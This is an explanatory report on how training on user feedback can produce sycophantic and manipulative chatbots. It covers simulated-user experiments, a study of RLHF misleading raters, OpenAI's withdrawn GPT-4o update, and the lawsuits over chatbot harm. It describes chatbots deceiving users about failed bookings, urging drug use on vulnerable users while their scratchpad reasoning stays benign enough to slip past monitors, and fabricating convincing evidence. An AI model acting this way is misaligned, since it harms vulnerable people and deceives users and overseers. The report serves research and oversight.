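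This result is worrying for anyone who filters training data, because a model can learn harmful behaviour from the pattern of ratings even when every example is acceptable. However, the rising number of rejections was a clear warning, and a company that tracked it could have stopped the training. The warning would be fainter if only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, since a perfect judge might then reject only about 2 per cent of conversations.

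In the tasks involving bookings and risky actions, the judge missed subtler manipulation. After filtering, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had shown the judge the hidden error and told it that concealing errors was deceptive, but this hardly helped.

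The judge was more useful as a final check than as a filter on training data. If it had blocked replies before users saw them, it would have stopped most of the harm in therapy talk and politics. But it would not have corrected what the chatbot had learned, and it would still have missed subtle steering.

A better remedy for the booking problem would be for the company to ask travellers for a rating after they have checked their tickets. An honest error message would then probably get a better rating than a false confirmation. This would not work for every kind of advice, because some harms take years to appear and some users never connect them with the chatbot.

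### Kind reasons for harmful advice

Williams and colleagues also looked at how a trained chatbot explained its answers. They had trained it on a therapy population in which 10 per cent of users were susceptible, without asking it to write out its reasoning. After training, they told it to write its goals in a private scratchpad before replying, and to keep asking itself why it had those goals.

One invented user was a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid that exhaustion would lose him his job. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose. In its scratchpad, the chatbot described this as a way to help him feel better and keep his income, but also mentioned validating his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the researchers changed only his character traits, making him open to other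 ways of managing stress, the chatbot warned him against a relapse.

In most scratchpads, the chatbot justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only a few contained openly harmful motives. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user painfully. The chatbot still recommended it and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". But it answered no when the researchers asked it directly whether recommending drug use was ever excusable.

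The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who invent good reasons for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and that their instructions pushed the chatbot unusually hard to find deeper motives. Whatever the chatbot intended, a monitor that searched the scratchpads only for admissions of bad intent would miss most of this behaviour, because the text usually expresses concern for the user.

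### Were the users built to be fooled?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the chatbot merely learned what the design allowed. The booking tool failed every time. The susceptible therapy users consistently preferred encouragement, and their notes identified them almost perfectly. Real people are less predictable, and most never rate an answer.

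Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They reply that they wanted to show that this behaviour can emerge in plausible circumstances, and were not estimating how often it happens. Since 2 per cent of users were enough, a critic would have to believe that hardly anyone gives feedback of this kind. The researchers list several reasons to expect some of it:

- People like answers that support their opinions.
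- They vote before the long-term effects appear.
- They cannot see everything the chatbot has done.
- A few deliberately reward harmful answers.

The reply makes a convincing case that this could happen, and there is good evidence for its first reason in particular, including the experiment in which people gave higher ratings to sycophantic advice about their quarrels. It says much less about how large the risk is in a commercial chatbot. The chatbots in the simulations trained only on user ratings, apart from the safety data in some runs, whereas Meta balanced hearts against other rewards and saw only a small rise in safety violations. But Meta's published figures are averages over all users, so targeted harm would be hard to see in them.

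Williams and colleagues also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts, including the death in Belgium, involved companies known to train on user feedback. This is a reason to investigate, but the cases are too few to show a connection. Companies that publish their methods are also easier to suspect than those that don't.

### People who approved wrong answers

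The researchers' reply also relied on a study of real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. They paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program, to judge the models' output from before and after RLHF. The raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

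Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but the raters approved of their answers more often. The table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
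| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the second reading experiment, raters misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, more than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often in its arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that raters had time to write. One of its programs passed all the rater's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the version written before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58 per cent of the full set.

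These results now look much weaker as evidence about normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model received only about the first 480 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that was too little to determine the right answer. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users, which had used the evidence he was now criticising.

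Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full story, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the story short again, as in the original experiment, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model, which had also been trained with about a third of its prompts cut short.

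According to the critique, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That is true of some raters, but it does not justify hiding the story from the answering model. The raters' results still show that a model can fool hurried people more easily after training on a reward for sounding right. They do not show that this usually happens when the model has the information it needs. The booking experiment resembles the original reading test because the chatbot could not make a successful booking, so it could earn a good rating only by misleading or distracting the user.

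Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, but they distinguish paid raters from users. A chatbot normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. It may know a great deal about a user, which makes it possible to target that user specifically.

### Vulnerable people in real conversations

The best evidence about how many real users might be susceptible comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, which also found that conversations with "disempowerment potential" got more thumbs-up than average. Besides those rated conversations, the researchers used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million ordinary ones from one week in December 2025.

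About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as an acute crisis. Both rates are far below 2 per cent, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and over 300,000 of the second every day. The classifiers can make mistakes, and another company's users might differ.

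Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. It was more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment or dependence on the chatbot.

This looks like the pattern in the simulated therapy sessions, but it has another possible explanation. People in a crisis may ask for reassurance more often, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with everyone will then agree with them more often. Sharma and colleagues found that users usually asked for validation and then built on it. In some conversations, the chatbot used words such as "CONFIRMED" about supposed conspiracies against the user, whose beliefs became more elaborate during the conversation. The study does not show that Claude had learned to treat vulnerable people differently.

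Signs of actual harm were even rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages drafted by the chatbot to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice do not return to the same conversation to say so.

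The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Newer Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects.

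For a company that trains on votes, the two findings matter more together than separately, because vulnerable people are numerous enough to supply many examples and at least some of them approve of answers that may harm them. The milder result of Sharma and colleagues' best-of-N test is not evidence that a system learning directly from thumbs-up is safe, because the reward model in that test was trained on broader judgements.

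### Tests that look for different treatment

A company can look for targeting by changing the user while keeping the question the same, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner. It could send 500 requests for advice twice, once with notes suggesting that the user depends on the chatbot and once with notes suggesting that the user doesn't, and compare the answers. If 3 per cent of answers are harmful in one set and 40 per cent in the other, the problem is obvious, however good the average looks. The company would have to try many kinds of notes, because the clue could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. In a discussion of their summary, the researchers suggested that periodic tests using the stored memories of actual users would also be cheap enough to run.

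The designer is responsible for running such tests, because users see only their own conversations. A susceptible user who votes honestly cannot know that other people with the same problem are getting better advice. Since the 2024 experiments, companies can hardly say they couldn't have foreseen this kind of harm.

Research on measuring manipulation has moved on to experiments with people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed what people believed or did. Some of the decisions had real stakes. The distinction is useful for companies that train on feedback, because a clumsy attempt to manipulate may do no harm today but become effective after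 more training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) deals with measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

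## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to praise almost anything people told it. The company published two explanations, and employees later told journalists more about the decision to release the update.

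### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had introduced in May 2024. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Chief executive Sam Altman announced that Friday that OpenAI had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

Over the weekend, users posted examples of the new personality and complained about it, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, it replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious faults, including that the model had fuelled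 anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, because this was much quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that it dated from late March. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and this version was one of them. OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

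### How the votes tipped the balance

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail in a second explanation, published on 2 May. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' votes, more recent data, and changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations.

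Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the total reward is the primary signal plus half the score for expected votes, and that flattery wins more votes when the chatbot remembers personal details.

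| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Expected votes, without memory | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Expected votes, with memory | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total with memory only | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Total with votes only | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Total with votes and memory | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The flattering answer beats the candid one if the company adds both memory and votes, but not if it adds only one, so engineers who tested the changes separately would see no problem. Memory may have mattered less in the real update, since OpenAI said only that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse and that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

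OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It did not publish the weight it gave to votes, the number of votes it used, or what the primary signal measured. It also did not say whether it had retrained the model without the votes to see if the flattery disappeared, which would have been the most direct test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the explanation more firmly, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and concluded that the company had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. This explanation is plausible, and Meta's experience with hearts supports it, but outsiders cannot check it.

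### The decision to launch

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Offline tests measured its performance on fixed sets of questions, and safety tests mainly assessed whether it might help malicious users. Staff who knew the Model Spec well had long conversations with it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also tried the update on a small share of users in an A/B test and examined votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

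The offline tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

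The New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four unnamed employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language.

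Three employees also said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but then OpenAI's account left out an important warning. OpenAI has not released the Slack messages, which could settle the question.

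The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also trained the model to earn. If users' votes overrate flattery, the training and the test contain the same error. The experts provided a different kind of evidence, so their doubts deserved more weight than the number of testers might suggest.

OpenAI's managers had a reasonable case for releasing the update. The experts' complaint was vague, some of them were more concerned about a change in tone, and a company that stopped every release over complaints about tone would release very little. But the managers could have delayed the update for a week or so and asked people to score its answers to a few hundred bad business plans. OpenAI considered the update fairly subtle, so a short delay would have done little harm. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill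 and Valentino-DeVries.

Daily return visits were also weak evidence that ChatGPT was doing people good. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

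OpenAI rightly did not blame the users who voted on responses, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". As with Microsoft's Tay, many people contributed to the release, but here OpenAI made a specific decision to launch despite the experts' doubts. It has not said who made that decision.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark came in an account of the company's debates from 2020 onwards about the companion app Replika, so it is evidence of a general warning, not of what managers knew about HH.

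Despite the public reaction, the A/B test may have been right about what most users liked. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the test averaged the reactions of everyone in it, including people who never post about ChatGPT. Screenshots also showed people that the chatbot was calling everybody a genius, which a user in the test could not have noticed. OpenAI did not publish the votes from that weekend, so HH may have remained popular with most users until OpenAI withdrew it.

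### Why people vote for agreement

The journal Science published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in 2026. Besides the experiments on quarrels, the researchers compared 11 language models with people, using general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and thousands of statements describing harmful actions.

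Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the models endorsed the user 49 per cent more often than people did on the advice requests and Reddit posts. They endorsed the harmful actions 47 per cent of the time. The endorsement was often hard to recognise. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

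For general advice and harmful actions, the researchers' main measure counted only answers that explicitly supported or opposed what the user had done. The median model gave 885 such answers to the 3,027 requests for general advice. On the Reddit posts, all of which came from writers who were in the wrong, the models had to give a bare verdict, and the preprint reports that they sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A model that guessed at random would do about the same, so the result shows poor judgement but does not by itself show that the models were flattering anyone.

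The experiments give better evidence about what people reward. The published study had more than 2,400 participants, and the preprint describes two experiments with 1,604 of them. In one, people read about somebody else's dispute, imagined themselves in it, and read an AI answer that took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows the differences between the average ratings given by people who got the sycophantic version and those given by the other group.

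| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

A preference of 9 per cent is modest, and it comes from survey ratings rather than thumbs-up feedback. But even a modest preference can have a large effect once a company trains a model on it.

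People may vote for sycophantic answers partly because they do not recognise them as sycophantic. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the other chatbot, so many apparently thought they were rewarding a fair opinion. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

If a chatbot persuades a user not to apologise to a friend, the user may be pleased with the advice even though the friend suffers most of the harm. Better-informed users would not fully solve this problem, because the thumbs-up button records only the user's opinion, not the friend's.

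The comparison in these experiments was rather extreme. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although they had deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have preferred the flattering chatbot mainly because they disliked unfair criticism. Neither experiment in the preprint included a chatbot that criticised users only when they deserved it, so the preference for flattery over good advice may be smaller than the table suggests.

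The 2026 review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* calls the study pivotal and treats sycophancy as a psychological and social safety problem. The study gives reason for concern, but participants reported their intentions straight after one conversation, and the experiments did not measure how many later apologised.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users, and immediately cut off access to the old model. Platformer reported a large backlash, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

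These users had tried both models and asked for the old one, some for serious reasons, which makes it harder to argue that a company should simply discount votes for an agreeable chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Willison relayed the argument that people who relied on the model for advice about their lives could experience its removal as "a sudden and unpleasant loss". One user wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it", Fortune (2026) reported.

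Emotional attachment was only part of the demand. A researcher at Syracuse University found it clearly expressed in about 27 per cent of posts from the #Keep4o campaign. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in general. With 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people.

A company that overrides its users' choices should be able to give a better reason than its managers' opinion that people ought to prefer a more reserved chatbot. One possible reason is that users do not know what they are approving, as the experiments suggest. This reason becomes weaker if the company tells users plainly that the chatbot is too agreeable and they still want it. Even then, harm to other people, including the friend who never gets an apology, remains a reason to override their choice.

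The harm may also fall on a small group of users whom the majority's votes do not protect. In October 2025, Altman said GPT-4o was a model that "some users really love" and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He had told reporters in August that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wished, but not to the point where people in "really fragile mental states get exploited accidentally" (Fortune, 2025). That principle is reasonable, but it does not settle how much harm to a few people should outweigh a benefit to many.

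OpenAI could also try to give users the warmth they asked for without the agreement. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the researchers varied the chatbot's tone separately from its verdict. Agreement affected people's judgement of who was right, but a friendly tone did not. This suggests a warm chatbot can still tell people when they are wrong. But the participants read only one answer, and somebody who has confided in a chatbot for months might find the same tone more persuasive.

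GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings could increase sycophancy if a model learns to respond to requests for warmth with approval, so a company should test whether each one makes the chatbot more likely to agree with bad ideas.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it releases models:

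- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would first go to volunteers.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. These are sensible remedies for what went wrong. The power to block a launch would have meant that the expert testers' doubts could stop the update in April.

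Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered the later GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also gave 15 days' notice before GPT-4o's final removal, after giving none when it removed the model in August.

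But OpenAI still had a strong commercial reason to please users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes him as putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research.

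A target for daily users means that the staff who approve a launch may again have to choose between releasing a popular model and heeding a colleague's doubts. The target does not prove that OpenAI broke its promises, because a chatbot can attract people by being more useful. OpenAI makes these launch decisions in private, but it could make its promises easier to check by publishing each update's sycophancy score and saying whether any expert testers had objected to the release.

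OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and it probably understates demand, because the model was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month and selected it from a submenu for every new chat.

People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal, whose report To Vima republished, another reason. They said OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, which had by then led to several lawsuits. These sources are also anonymous, but their account would explain why the company withdrew a model it could have kept selling to a loyal minority. The withdrawal applied only to ChatGPT. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring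 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### How sycophantic are newer models?

Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it left ChatGPT. Its successors therefore scored lower, but the ranking does not show how much lower or whether their scores were low enough.

Another test, ELEPHANT, avoids the main weakness of the Reddit verdicts by checking whether a model supports both sides of the same moral conflict. *When the market asks no price* (2026) cites a finding that models did this in 48 per cent of cases. A model that decided each side's case by coin toss would support both about 25 per cent of the time, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the same test, models protected users' self-image up to 46 percentage points more than people did.

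Measurements like these go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues ran their evaluations between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time Science published the results, OpenAI had retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT. None of these figures covers the leading models of October 2026, so it is unclear from them whether the problem has shrunk since.

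Sycophancy seems possible to reduce. Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A company that judged this change by an A/B test of thumbs-up votes might well reject it.

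## Lawsuits that blame chatbot design for harm

By December 2026, bereaved families, injured users and nine American states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and many of them blamed its tendency to agree with users. Most of the suits claim that ChatGPT is a badly designed product, and that claim could force OpenAI to disclose what it rewarded in training. Nearly everything in the complaints is still an allegation. No court appears to have ruled on whether rewarding a chatbot for approval or engagement makes it defective.

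### Four legal routes

In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product was dangerous because of how its maker designed it, even if every copy worked as planned. The plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, so lawyers call this strict liability. California courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages, taking into account whether a safer design was practical. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must justify the design under the risk-benefit test.

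A failure-to-warn claim concerns a risk that the maker knew or could have known about and that users would not have recognised themselves. In a negligence claim, which concerns the company's conduct, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the harm.

State attorneys general often enforce laws that prohibit companies from using unfair or deceptive practices against consumers. In many states, they do not have to prove that the practice injured a particular person.

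Most complaints combine several legal theories. Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in April 2026, adds negligent entrustment, which normally means handing something dangerous to a person unfit to use it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming what she described as an intense emotional relationship with one of the company's chatbots. She blamed the product's design and the way it interacted with him, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

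The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing first that the First Amendment's protection of free speech rules out such claims against media and technology companies. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces this argument.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which Garcia accused of helping to build the technology.

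The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would allow a claim. The ruling did not establish that Character.AI was defective, and other courts can disagree with it.

Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas matters for claims about engagement. A missing age check clearly belongs to the app, but flattery is harder to classify because it comes from training and reaches the user as words. A plaintiff could argue that the reward signal is as much a part of the design as an age check, because the company chose it before any conversation took place. The company could reply that the harm came from a message. The ruling did not settle whether a reward signal belongs to the app or to its ideas.

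In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). According to MLex's *OpenAI*, they claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

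Their case is one of eight that other families' lawyers described in a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it. They blame its memory for intimate details, humanlike empathy, "heightened sycophancy", push towards longer conversations, and constant availability.

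OpenAI denied the allegations in November 2025. It argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT at least partly caused his death, if anything could be said to have caused it. It also said that he had been at risk long before and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Misuse does not automatically excuse a manufacturer from liability. Carmakers have to plan for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though crashing is not an intended use of a car. OpenAI could likewise foresee that some unhappy teenagers would confide in a chatbot that will talk about anything. A jury can still divide the fault between the company and the user. If it set damages at $10 million and assigned 30 per cent of the fault to the user, the company would owe $7 million.

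Elish's moral crumple zone is a reason to be cautious about such a division. Adam could read ChatGPT's messages, but neither he nor his parents could see what its training had rewarded.

OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals is stronger, because it suggests that the safeguards often worked and makes the cause of the death harder to prove. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A design that prolongs conversations could therefore make ChatGPT more dangerous, even if training never rewarded a harmful answer.

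Adam died on 11 April 2025, before OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update of 24 April that it withdrew later that month. The Raines therefore need evidence about the earlier versions he used. Altman's complaint about sycophancy may help them because it also covered an update from late March. OpenAI's account of the users' votes concerned only the April update, so it doesn't help them.

In February 2026, a judge grouped Raine with 11 other cases so that one court could manage them all. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also halted challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Raine appears not to have gone to trial by then, or to have had any ruling on its design claims.

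### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection fits a chatbot poorly, because the company's own model writes the answer.

A company could reply that the model learned from other people's text and was responding to a user's prompt. That argument seems weak, since most human authors also learn from other people's books and answer other people's questions. Character Technologies would have a better argument than OpenAI because users write many of its characters, but it did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the Garcia case. How the law applies to text written by a chatbot remains largely unsettled.

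The free-speech defence is in tension with Section 230. Presenting the chatbot's answers as the company's own expression helps a First Amendment defence, but Section 230 protects the company only for information that came from somebody else. Although American courts let defendants plead inconsistent defences, an argument that succeeds on one could damage the other.

Training on engagement may also weaken the free-speech defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's selection of posts as expression, but it left open the case of algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. A chatbot trained only on users' votes would come close to that case. OpenAI can answer that it also trains ChatGPT to follow the Model Spec, which looks much more like an editorial policy.

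OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product. It did so in October 2026 in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). In November it told a federal court in California that ChatGPT was a changing online service rather than a fixed, tangible object, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If courts agree, strict liability claims will probably fail, but negligence claims could continue, because service providers can be negligent too.

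Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes rulings in which courts considered whether a particular feature resembles something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard, rather than whether software in general is a product. This approach suits plaintiffs who object to one identifiable choice. It is harder to use against sycophancy, which is not a single feature, although companies do choose how much weight to give users' votes.

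### The suits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued the company, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

The plaintiffs' main allegation is that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was not, especially for children. They cite the sycophancy of some models, and how the models imitate emotion, as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

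Iowa's lawsuit relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona's challenges both the marketing and the design of ChatGPT, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by minors. OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

Private plaintiffs filed more cases the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges in its complaint that the platform is designed to maximise engagement, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). His father said the chatbot had convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

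| Litigation | Main complaint | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | A chatbot's design harmed a child | Settled in January |
| 33 coordinated California cases, including Raine | ChatGPT was defective and built dependency | No known ruling on design |
| Nine state suits | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Filed in June and October |
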